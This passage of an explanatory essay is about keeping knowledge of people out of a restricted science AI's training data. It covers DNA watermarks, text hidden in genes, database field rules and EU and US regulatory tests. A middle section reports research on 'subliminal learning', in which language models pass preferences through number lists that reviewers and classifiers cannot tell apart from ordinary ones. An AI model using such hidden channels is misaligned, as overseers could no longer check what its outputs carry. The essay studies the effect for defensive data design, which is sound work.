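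An AI meant for chemistry or materials science has little need for patient records, so its developers should probably leave them out. If the AI is meant for medical research, they could drop the three chapters, the complaints, the visits and the psychiatric prescriptions, and keep physical diagnoses and test results. That would rule out most work on depression and some on dementia. The data would also still reveal some of the doctors' thinking, since even a normal result on a test for heart damage shows that somebody suspected a heart attack.

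## DNA and number strings: messages in a closed alphabet

Biologists have written English in DNA, although its vocabulary is much smaller than the ICD's. DNA has only four symbols, the *bases* A, C, G and T, and reading more genomes never turns up a fifth. The closure test would therefore rate it one of the safest fields in any database, despite the English written in it. Language models have also picked up preferences from each other through strings of digits.

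### The text in a synthetic bacterium

In 2010, Gibson, Glass and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) reported in *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome* that they had built a bacterium's entire genome from a computer file and used it to take over a living cell. They copied most of the genome from a natural species, *Mycoplasma mycoides*. To tell the synthetic version, JCVI-syn1.0, from the natural one, they replaced nonessential parts with four "watermark" sequences. Anyone can download the genome from GenBank, a public database.

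The watermarks contain English text in a private code. Cells read genes in groups of three bases, and each triplet normally stands for one of the amino acids that make up proteins. In the watermarks, each triplet stands for a typed character instead. There are 4³ = 64 triplets, which is enough for capital letters, digits and punctuation. JCVI published the sequences without the code, but outsiders soon worked it out. *Using Arc to decode Venter's secret DNA watermark* (2010), a programmer's blog post, gives most of the table. After a short marker, the first watermark begins:

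| Triplet | GTT | CGA | ATA | TTT | CTA | TAG | CTG | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | J | . | space | C | R | A | I | G |

The line continues "VENTER INSTITUTE 2009". The alphabet follows, then a small web page with an email address for anyone who deciphers the code. The other three watermarks list 46 names and contain one quotation each, including one credited to James Joyce and one to Richard Feynman.

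The blog post reports finding no order in the table, but part of it looks deliberate. TAA and TAG, which make the cell stop building a protein, stand for E and A. These letters are so common in English that the two triplets make up more than a sixth of the second watermark. A cell translating the text would therefore soon stop, and Gibson's team wanted to limit such translation.

An engineer might approve a tissue column because it has only 64 permitted values, none of which can mention Dana. DNA also has only 64 triplets, but sequences of them spell the names of 46 people in the watermarks, including one called Dana. A word-list filter that checked each triplet would miss these names and flag CAT and TAG, which stand for Y and A here.

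### Whether a model could read the watermarks

The paper gives the watermarks' lengths as 1,246, 1,081, 1,109 and 1,222 bases. Together, these 4,658 bases make up about 0.4% of the 1,077,947-base genome and can hold at most about 1,550 characters. According to the coordinates in Gibson and colleagues' supporting material, each watermark occupies 176 fewer bases than its stated length. The stated lengths probably include the joining sequences at the ends of each manufactured piece, which add up to exactly 176 bases. Without those sequences and the markers, the text is about 1,280 characters long, or roughly 200 words.

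This is plenty for a codebreaker who knows English. A rule of thumb from cryptography divides the information in the key by the redundancy of each character. There are 64! ways to assign 64 characters to 64 triplets, so the key contains log₂ 64! ≈ 296 bits. English carries perhaps 1.5 bits per character, while a triplet could carry 6, so each character gives away about 4.5 bits:

296 / 4.5 ≈ 66 characters

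The watermarks therefore contain about twenty times as much text as a codebreaker needs in principle, but the programmer struggled at first. *Decoding the secret DNA code in Venter's synthetic bacterium* (2010), an earlier post, describes looking for repeated patterns and testing 15,360 ways of encoding part of the word "triumph", without success. The programmer then succeeded by guessing that the code used triplets and searching for a phrase from the quotations, which JCVI had already announced.

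The later post shows why this works. Take the phrase "LIFE OUT OF LIFE":

1. The program slides the phrase along the list of triplets and pairs each character with a triplet.
2. It rejects a position if one triplet would have to stand for two characters, or one character for two triplets.
3. The phrase has 16 characters, counting spaces, but only 8 different ones. The other 8 repeat earlier characters, so their triplets must repeat too.
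4. In random DNA, each repeat has a 1 in 64 chance of matching, so a given position fits with a probability of at most 64⁻⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The program found a match in the second watermark, which gave it eight entries in the table. Longer quotations supplied more, and the alphabet in the first watermark helped fill in the rest.

All of this relied on knowing English. A DNA model trained without English could learn that ATA is unusually common in these stretches and that some triplets tend to follow others, but nothing in the genome connects the triplets for "VENTER" with a person. Two hundred words are also far too few to learn a language from, and in a training set of a trillion bases, only about one base in 200 million would belong to a watermark. A model might memorise the sequences if the data contained many copies, but it wouldn't learn what they mean by memorising them.

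The watermarks are harmless because they contain so little text, not because they use a four-letter alphabet. Writing English in triplets keeps the order and frequency of its characters. A model trained on a large library stored in DNA could probably learn roughly as much English as it would from ordinary letters, once it had worked out where each triplet began.

### Messages inside working genes

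An engineer can delete the JCVI watermarks because their positions are public. Other messages are harder to remove. Liss, Daubert and colleagues (2012), in *Embedding Permanent Watermarks in Synthetic Genes*, hid text inside genes that still worked. Their method uses the fact that several triplets can stand for the same amino acid:

1. Convert each character to six binary digits. "GENE" becomes 100111 100101 101110 100101.
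2. For each amino acid with at least four possible triplets, rank the triplets by how often the host organism uses them.
3. Go along the gene and choose a triplet with an odd rank for each 1 and an even rank for each 0.

Writing "GENE" into an HIV gene this way changed 12 bases and left the protein the same. Liss and colleagues also wrote "AEQUOREA VICTORIA.", the name of a jellyfish, into the gene for a fluorescent protein from that jellyfish. In most of their tests, cells made about as much protein from the marked gene as from the unmarked one.

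An engineer can't cut out such a message without cutting out the gene. Translating the DNA into amino acids would erase the message, but it would also lose biological information, since the choice of triplet affects how much protein a cell makes. Translation can also reveal a message. Guinness World Records' *first synthetic genome to contain secret coded messages* describes an earlier JCVI genome, from 2008, whose watermarks spell names in the one-letter abbreviations for amino acids. One reads CRAIGVENTER, and another reads VENTERINSTITVTE, with V in place of U because no amino acid has the letter U.

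### Preferences passed on through numbers

Somebody had to compose the messages in these genomes. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on information through numbers without anybody composing a message, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. In van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, the authors repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download:

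1. They told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. They gave it short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. They collected 30,000 replies.
3. A filter rejected any reply that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a *student*, a fresh copy of the same original model, on these lists.
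5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The control was a second student trained on numbers from a copy that had no instruction about animals. Any difference between the students should therefore come from the teacher's preference and not from training on numbers in general.

The students often picked up the preference, including when it concerned a person. When the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But when the preference was for elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students were less likely than the control to name the animal. A third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any preference.

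The lists didn't contain an obvious code, so a reviewer who looked for suspicious numbers would probably find nothing. Both teachers and controls favoured numbers such as 123 and 678, and a simple classifier trained to distinguish panda lists from control lists had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance.

A smaller set of numbers strengthened the effect, contrary to what Van der Weijden and colleagues expected. For nearly every animal, students learned more from single digits than from two-digit numbers, and more from two-digit numbers than from three-digit ones. A rough calculation shows why a smaller vocabulary need not weaken the effect. If each of the 10,000 lists contains ten digits, together they can carry 100,000 × log₂ 10, or about 332,000 bits, while identifying one animal out of ten takes only 3.3 bits.

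### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for a teacher and student that start with the same *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A toy network with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the idea. Its score for some digit is a + b, and its score for pandas is b.

Raising b to 1 produces a teacher whose scores are both 1. A student starts from zero and trains only to match the teacher's digit score. Since a and b affect that score equally, training raises them together until each is 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's digit score, but its panda score has also risen to 0.5.

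If a different network calculated its digit score as a − b, the same training would raise a to 0.5 and lower b to −0.5. This would weaken the student's preference for pandas, even though the student matched the same digit.

For small changes in a larger network, let d be the list of changes that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J describe how each weight affects the outputs. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's changes is

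d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher overall, unless the teacher's changes have no effect on the numbers. This doesn't guarantee that every preference moves the same way, as the results for elephants, dogs and tigers show.

Later work suggests that shared starting weights help but aren't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia language models that shared different parts of their history. They counted how many students were more likely than every control student to name the target animal.

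| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were stronger than chance would explain. A few students gained a lot even without a shared start, by as much as 61 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. In a second family of models, OLMo, pairs from the same trained model again did best, but sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage. The effect also transferred weakly between Pythia and OLMo.

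It is unclear what feature of the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no pattern in their order. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. In Cloud's earlier experiments on a larger model, shuffling the numbers across all the lists removed most of the effect.

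The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 97.9% when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but stayed at about 20% or less with different ones. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students by adding a small set of new weights, a method called LoRA, and the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the original weights instead. Tang and colleagues did get transfer by adjusting all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA.

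### Recovering English from the numbers

The number lists contain more than a vague tendency. In Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the researchers recovered English instructions close to the ones the teacher had received. They relied on the fact that the true instruction should make the teacher's numbers less surprising to the original model than any other instruction would. If s* is the teacher's instruction and s is a guess, then on average

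loss(s) = Ent(numbers | s*) + D(s* ‖ s)

The first term is the randomness that remains even with the right instruction. The second term measures how differently the model would continue the lists under the two instructions, and is zero when they are the same.

Hu and colleagues adjusted an artificial instruction, made of numbers rather than words, until the model predicted the lists well with it, because trying every possible English instruction would take too long. They then asked the model to put it into English and kept the wording that gave the lowest loss. The loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the true one and 0.437 with the recovered ones. In 18 of 20 trials, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One recovered instruction, from a teacher model with a preference for cats, described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

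The original model was the key to the message, as the triplet table was for the watermarks, and someone without it would see only numbers. Hu and colleagues could sometimes recover the preference even when a student trained on the lists showed no sign of it, so a student's normal behaviour doesn't prove that the numbers carry no preference.

### Instrument readings and filled-in values

None of this suggests that a restricted AI would pick up preferences from a thermometer. The teacher's numbers carried its preference about pandas because the same weights produced both. The student had similar weights, so learning the numbers changed its preferences too. A thermometer has no such weights. Its readings can still reveal where it was or how somebody rounded them, but a model would learn those things from ordinary patterns in the data.

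Many scientific databases also contain values that nobody measured. If a sensor fails, someone may use a model to estimate the missing readings, and researchers often train networks to imitate slow simulations. A trained network might have learned preferences to pass on, unlike a simulation that only solves physical equations.

Suppose a laboratory trains a restricted AI on measurements, then makes a copy and trains it further on its operators' comments, so that the copy learns something about what the operators like. If the laboratory uses the copy to fill gaps in its temperature records and then trains the original on the completed records, some of what the copy learned about the operators could pass to the original, because the two models share nearly all their history. This could happen even if every new value were a plausible temperature. Rounding the values might not prevent it, given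 the results with single digits.

The effect would probably be weaker in a restricted AI than in these experiments. The students had learned English, so training only had to change their attitude to an animal or politician they already had a concept of. A restricted AI may have no concept of an operator to attach a preference to. Tang and colleagues also found that models early in their training acquired very little from fully trained teachers, at least when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can strengthen skills as well as preferences. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. But those answers were ordinary text, and the student could already count letters to some extent.

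A developer can avoid most of the risk by recording which values came from instruments and which came from models. If the missing values matter, the developer should fill them with a separate model trained without human text or feedback. Training that model from its own random initialization would reduce the risk of transfer, and it would have no information about people to pass on.

### What an alphabet permits and what a dataset contains

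The size of an alphabet limits how much a dataset can say. If a column has n entries and each can take k values, it can hold at most n log₂ k bits. Writing D for the whole column and H for the facts about people,

I(H; D) ≤ Ent(D) ≤ n log₂ k

This limit is useful when n is small. Five entries from a list of 64 tissues can carry at most 30 bits of information about anyone. But a million entries can hold six million bits, enough to encode a million characters in JCVI's triplet code, about the length of a long novel.

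A real tissue column won't contain an encoded novel, because the samples determine most of the entries. How each value was chosen matters more than the 64-value limit, which does little to keep one out.

| Column | Permitted symbols | Bits per symbol | What determined the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural genome | 4 | 2 | Mostly evolution |
| JCVI watermarks | 4 | 2 | Researchers writing English |
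| Thermometer readings, by digit | 10 | 3.3 | The sample, the instrument and rounding |
| Teacher's single digits | 10 | 3.3 | A language model with a favourite animal |

You can't tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, by their symbols alone. ESM3's function tokens have the same problem, since each has only a few hundred possible values but comes from English descriptions.

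A closed vocabulary is better evidence against a hidden message when the entries are independent and somebody can check them against the world. If a second laboratory examines the same samples and identifies the same tissues, there is little room for one. Free choices are harder to check. Liss and colleagues could hide text in a gene because several triplets made the same protein, and the language models could pass on preferences because many continuations of a list were equally acceptable. An engineer reviewing a column with a closed vocabulary should therefore ask who or what chose between the acceptable values, and how many such choices the column contains.

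## Databases and rules that separate codes from free text

Separating a database's restricted fields from its free-text fields makes it easier to find out who chose each value. Many database designers try to do this for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and the contents of their databases show how well people follow the rules. Lawmakers have also begun to regulate AI models according to whether they produce language or what kind of data they were trained on.

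### Sample descriptions in public biology databases

Biologists who publish an experiment usually deposit a description of each sample, with fields such as species, tissue, sex and collection date. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) keeps these descriptions in its BioSample database, and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI) has a similar database called BioSamples. *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments* (Gonçalves and Musen, 2019) compared 11.4 million descriptions with the databases' own instructions. About 6.6 million came from NCBI and 4.8 million from EBI.

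NCBI publishes 452 standard field names and specifies what many of the fields should contain. Gonçalves and Musen tested five kinds of field that a program can easily check. In the table, "ontology" means a published catalogue of terms, such as the Gene Ontology.

| What the field should contain | Example | Values checked | Share that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term from a particular ontology | disease | 1,976,642 | 68% |
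| A value from a short list | sex | 4,165,320 | 8% |
| True or false | smoker | 7,585 | 73% |
| A whole number | host taxonomy ID | 163,535 | 26% |
| A date | collection date | About 1 million | 26% |

Altogether, about 27% of these 7.3 million values broke their rule. The 7.3 million are only 9% of the values in the NCBI database. The rest include measurements with units, which are harder to check, and free text.

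The short lists did best, but even they had invalid entries. NCBI permits ten values for sex, including "not collected", yet submitters also entered "makle", "castrated horse" and "Department I of Internal Medicine".

Most of the failures are probably less worrying than that. Gonçalves and Musen accepted only "true" and "false" in the true-or-false fields, so "yes" counted as an error. The disease "lung_squamous_carcinoma" failed only because of its underscores. A program could easily repair both, but it would have more difficulty with "ex-smoker", which a submitter wrote because neither "true" nor "false" was a good answer. Every entry in a field called "medication code" failed because the field required whole numbers and submitters had typed drug names.

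The field names are also partly free text. Submitters can invent their own, and 15% of the values in NCBI's database had one of 18,198 invented names. At EBI, 89% of values had a name that the submitter chose. Across both databases, Gonçalves and Musen found 33 ways of labelling a sample's age. An engineer who wanted to approve fields by name would have to read 33,143 names, which would take about 92 hours at ten seconds each.

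NCBI also offers templates that specify which fields a submitter must fill in. Gonçalves and Musen expected people who used a template to be more careful, but entries made with templates broke the rules more often in every group except dates. Submitters who have to fill in a field may enter a bad value when they don't have a good one. The underlying problem seems to be that NCBI wrote rules but didn't reject entries that broke them.

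EBI's curators match some values to standard terms after submission, and Gonçalves and Musen judged the results much better. Even so, 13% of the species names and 10% of the entries for sex didn't match a recognised term. Some entries for sex, such as "77/M", also contained a patient's age.

These figures come from 2017 copies of the databases, but cleaning the data is still a problem. *Extraction of biological terms using large language models* uses language models to find standard terms in BioSample descriptions. This method could work for a restricted AI if the language model can only pick from a published list. However, a model trained on human text would still choose between acceptable values, and its choices could reflect some of its preferences.

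### Four degrees of closure in FHIR

Hospitals have the same problem when they exchange records, because no list of codes covers everything a doctor might need to record. FHIR, HL7's standard for these exchanges, therefore doesn't divide fields into closed and open. Its designers attach a list to a field with one of four *binding strengths*, which HL7 defines roughly as follows:

| Strength | What the sender must do | Can text replace the code? |
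|---|---|---|
| Required | Use a code from the list | No |
| Extensible | Use a code from the list if one fits | Only if none fits |
| Preferred | Nothing, though HL7 encourages using the list | Yes |
| Example | Nothing, since the list is only an illustration | Yes |

Suppose a tissue field can hold either a code or text, and its list of codes includes "liver" but not "bile duct". Under a required binding, a laboratory with a bile duct sample has to use another listed value or, if the standard allows it, leave the field out. Under an extensible binding, the laboratory can write "bile duct", but it still has to use the code for liver samples. Under a preferred binding, it is encouraged to use the code for liver samples but can write "hepatic tissue" instead. An example binding doesn't encourage the laboratory to use the list.

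This is a more practical notion of closure than a vocabulary curve, because it specifies in advance what happens when no listed code fits. But a program can fully enforce only the required binding. Checking an extensible field means deciding whether one of the listed codes would have fitted, which requires human review according to HL7's definition.

Text can also add up when few records contain it. If laboratories fall back on text in 1% of a million records and write 100 characters each time, the column contains a million characters of prose. That is as long as the novel that could be encoded in a million tissue entries, and a model wouldn't have to decode it.

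A field with a required binding can still contain free text. Many FHIR fields use a type called CodeableConcept, which HL7 describes as plain text, one or more codes, or both. According to HL7's *Guidance for FHIR IG Creation*, a required binding on such a field means that text can't appear by itself. It can still appear next to the code, much like the notes in curly braces that UCUM allows beside a unit. The code may also have an English label, as in HL7's example of a pedometer reading, where code 55423-8 is labeled "Number of steps in unspecified time Pedometer".

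An engineer who wants a closed column from FHIR records should therefore select fields with required bindings, check that each code is on the list, and copy only the code. There may be few such fields. HL7 says the base standard generally avoids required bindings on CodeableConcept fields, although hospitals and national health services often add them in local versions.

In FHIR's terms, NCBI described many of its fields as if their bindings were required, but treated them as preferred in practice. The 68% failure rate for ontology terms shows how far practice departed from the description.

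### Health records without the doctors' notes

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a British service that collects general practitioners' records for medical research, shows that separating codes from notes can work on a very large scale. It holds records for over 71 million patients, and researchers used its data in 3,779 papers between 1988 and 2024, according to the government announcement *Global impact of UK health data resource highlighted in newly published paper*.

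During a consultation, a GP selects medical terms from a list and can type notes separately. The practice's software then sends the coded entries to CPRD. CPRD says it never receives patients' names, addresses, NHS numbers, full dates of birth or free-text medical notes. These are excluded to protect privacy, and CPRD's *The importance of patient records for improving health care* groups medical notes with names and addresses as identifying details.

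The rule leaves out all notes, whatever they say. A sentence about a cloudy blood sample is left out for the same reason as one about a patient's divorce, because both are in the notes. The rule is cruder than reading every note, but software can apply it to millions of records without anyone having to guess whether a sentence is harmless.

Nearly every field in CPRD's Aurum database is a number, a date or an identifier, according to the field list from CPRD (2024). A blood pressure reading, for example, is stored as a code for the type of measurement, a number, an identifier for the unit, and the limits of the normal range. The English meanings of the codes are in separate dictionary files, so anyone building a restricted AI can easily remove most of the English by leaving out those files, without changing the records.

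The data remain useful without the notes. *Data Resource Profile Update* (Sanchez-Santos, Axson and colleagues) lists recent studies based on CPRD's older GOLD database, including one that set new body-mass thresholds for obesity in different ethnic groups. But studies that use only codes miss important information in the free text, as Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016) point out in *What evidence is there for a delay in diagnostic coding of RA*. They used GPs' notes to look for delays in coding rheumatoid arthritis. A model given only the code could learn the wrong date for the start of the disease.

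CPRD's present rule was not always in force. The campaign group medConfidential cites evidence in *Free text, CPRD and yet another threat to medical confidentiality* that CPRD and its predecessor had collected free text. An engineer using old extracts should check which rule applied when they were made.

### Dosages and other short phrases

Prescription instructions are harder to classify than diagnoses or notes because they are written in English but mostly convey numbers. For example, a GP might write "one to two tablets up to four times a day", an instruction quoted in *Take up to eight tablets per day*.

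CPRD handles dosages with a lookup table. The prescription record contains an identifier, and a separate file of common dosages gives its meaning. The GOLD version of this file had 73,068 entries in June 2023 (CPRD, 2023) and 73,126 in April 2024 (CPRD, 2024). In May 2024, CPRD counted 148,495.

It seems much more likely that CPRD added a large batch of existing phrases to the file than that people suddenly started writing differently, since its medical dictionary grew by only 12 entries that month. A closure test would register the jump as a change in people's writing, so an engineer who monitors a vocabulary for sudden growth needs to know when the database's managers change their procedures.

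With 148,495 possible entries, a dosage identifier can carry about 17.2 bits, more than a Gene Ontology term. Reading the whole file at ten seconds per entry would take over 400 hours. Converting the phrases to numbers would be safer for a restricted AI:

1. "One to two tablets" gives a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2 per dose.
2. "Up to four times a day" gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4 doses.
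3. Multiplying the minimums and the maximums gives a range of 0 to 8 tablets a day.

This removes the English and keeps the uncertainty. If the engineer wants a single number instead, assuming one tablet four times a day gives 4, while assuming the maximum gives 8. According to *Take up to eight tablets per day*, assumptions like these considerably affect drug research, and studies rarely report them in full.

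CPRD releases another kind of short text according to how often it occurs. GPs' software records where a consultation took place or how it came about, and some of these descriptions could identify people. According to its field list, CPRD has anonymised only the most frequent descriptions and included them in the lookup file. It withholds the others until it can anonymise them, where that is feasible.

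An engineer could apply a similar rule to almost any column of short text by keeping only phrases that occur at least m times. If the column has N entries, at most N/m phrases can qualify, because each accounts for at least m entries. With a million entries and a minimum of 1,000 occurrences, the list has at most 1,000 phrases, which a reviewer could read in under three hours. A remark about Dana and the review would almost certainly be too rare to be kept.

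This turns an open field into a closed one without anyone having to design a vocabulary. A comment that one laboratory pastes into thousands of records could pass, so the engineer should also require each phrase to come from several laboratories. The rule would still delete rare scientific observations, which may be the most interesting ones.

### What a privacy rule leaves in

CPRD wants to prevent patients from being identified, whereas the builder of a restricted AI wants to prevent it from learning what people are like. Both aims are reasons to exclude free text, but they call for different treatment of many other fields. The Aurum database leaves out a patient's house number, which could identify the patient but would teach a model almost nothing about human thinking. It does record whether a GP considered a problem minor or significant, how urgently the GP referred the patient, and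 which member of staff made the entry. Over many patients, those fields could show how individual doctors make decisions.

Payment also affects what GPs record. A voluntary scheme introduced in 2004 rewarded practices in England for good care in particular areas, and CPRD says that record-keeping in those areas improved. A model could detect that some codes were recorded more completely after 2004 without a matching change in patients' health. The codes wouldn't show that payment was the reason, but the pattern would still reflect people responding to an incentive.

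Sorting fields by type doesn't fully solve the privacy problem, because a code can be revealing by itself and a column meant for numbers can contain something else. UK Biobank's guide to its GP records has separate steps for redacting potentially disclosive codes and for dealing with "numerical free-text fields".

A stricter option is to list the codes that may leave the practice, rather than sending every coded entry. England did this for pandemic research with a collection called GDPPR. According to UK LLC's *Understanding the GDPPR dataset*, it is a single table with 23 variables and about 43,000 codes in over 400 groups. A restricted AI's developers could review these groups much more easily than every code a GP might use, approving those about blood chemistry and rejecting those about family life.

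### The European test: can the model generate language?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply *general-purpose AI models*, such as documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of the training data. The law defines these models by their ability to do a wide range of tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a simpler indicative test with two conditions:

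- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. It also treats computer code as text, so COBOL would count as language by its standard, although Kuhn excluded COBOL from the controlled natural languages.

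Generating language isn't decisive, however. A model that meets both conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that fails them can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines apply this to several mixed cases, each involving 10²⁴ operations. A speech transcriber produces text, and a music generator may sing lyrics, but neither counts if that is all it does well. A sound-effects model whose speech doesn't stay consistent through a brief conversation also technically meets the conditions but is too narrow to count. Models for chess or weather are narrow too, and they normally fail the language condition as well.

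The guidelines don't settle whether a string such as C₆H₁₂O₆ or F32.1 is text. This would rarely matter for a specialised chemistry or medical model, which would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway. It could matter for a STEM AI that worked across many sciences, because the Commission could treat it as general-purpose even if it never produced a sentence.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement with fines began a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

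As a test for a restricted AI, this would be misplaced because it checks what the system outputs rather than what it has learned. A program that recommends videos may have a detailed model of what people want but be unable to write a word, so it would fail the language condition, as a weather model does. Testing outputs does have the advantage that an outsider can do it without seeing the training data.

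### The American test: is the data mainly biological?

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, October 2023) took the opposite approach and based its rules on what went into a model. It required companies to report on their security and safety testing for the most powerful models. Until officials wrote a fuller definition, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins.

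President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. The order's test is still a useful example of how a rule based on data type treats mixtures.

The word "primarily" was the weak point. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* takes it to mean a majority of the training data. On that reading, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B was covered, since its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, also passed 10²³ operations and was trained partly on protein and gene databases, but most of its data was text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it.

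Epoch AI also describes a larger gap. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically sees around ten trillion tokens, while public databases contain roughly seven billion distinct protein sequences. If proteins average 300 amino acids and each amino acid is one token, these sequences would total 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21% of the training data. Training on them would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 21 times the biological threshold and over three times what xTrimoPGLM-100B used, but the developer would not have to report the model.

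The share can also depend on how a developer counts the data. Suppose a model trains on 600 billion DNA bases and 300 billion tokens of English. If each base is one token, DNA makes up 67% of the data. If the tokeniser groups the bases in sixes, there are only 100 billion DNA tokens, and the share falls to 25%. The developer could therefore move the model across the threshold without changing the biological data.

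The two tests can give opposite answers for the same model. In the table, the first two verdicts in the European column come from the Commission's examples, and the other two are inferences from its test. The American column is based on the order as it stood before Trump revoked it.

| Model | European guidelines | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 10²⁴ operations | Not general-purpose | Not covered |
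| Speech transcriber, 10²⁴ operations | Generates text, but too narrow | Not covered |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained on proteins | Probably not general-purpose | Covered |
| Galactica-120B, trained mostly on text | Probably general-purpose | Probably not covered |

A rule that a restricted AI must train "primarily" on measurements would have the same flaw as the American order. Even if 99% of ten trillion tokens were instrument readings, the remaining 1% could be 100 billion tokens of English. That is more than 300 times as much text as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood when given the biology they had been missing. A limit on the total amount of prose would be harder to evade than a limit on its share, because a developer couldn't meet it by adding measurements.
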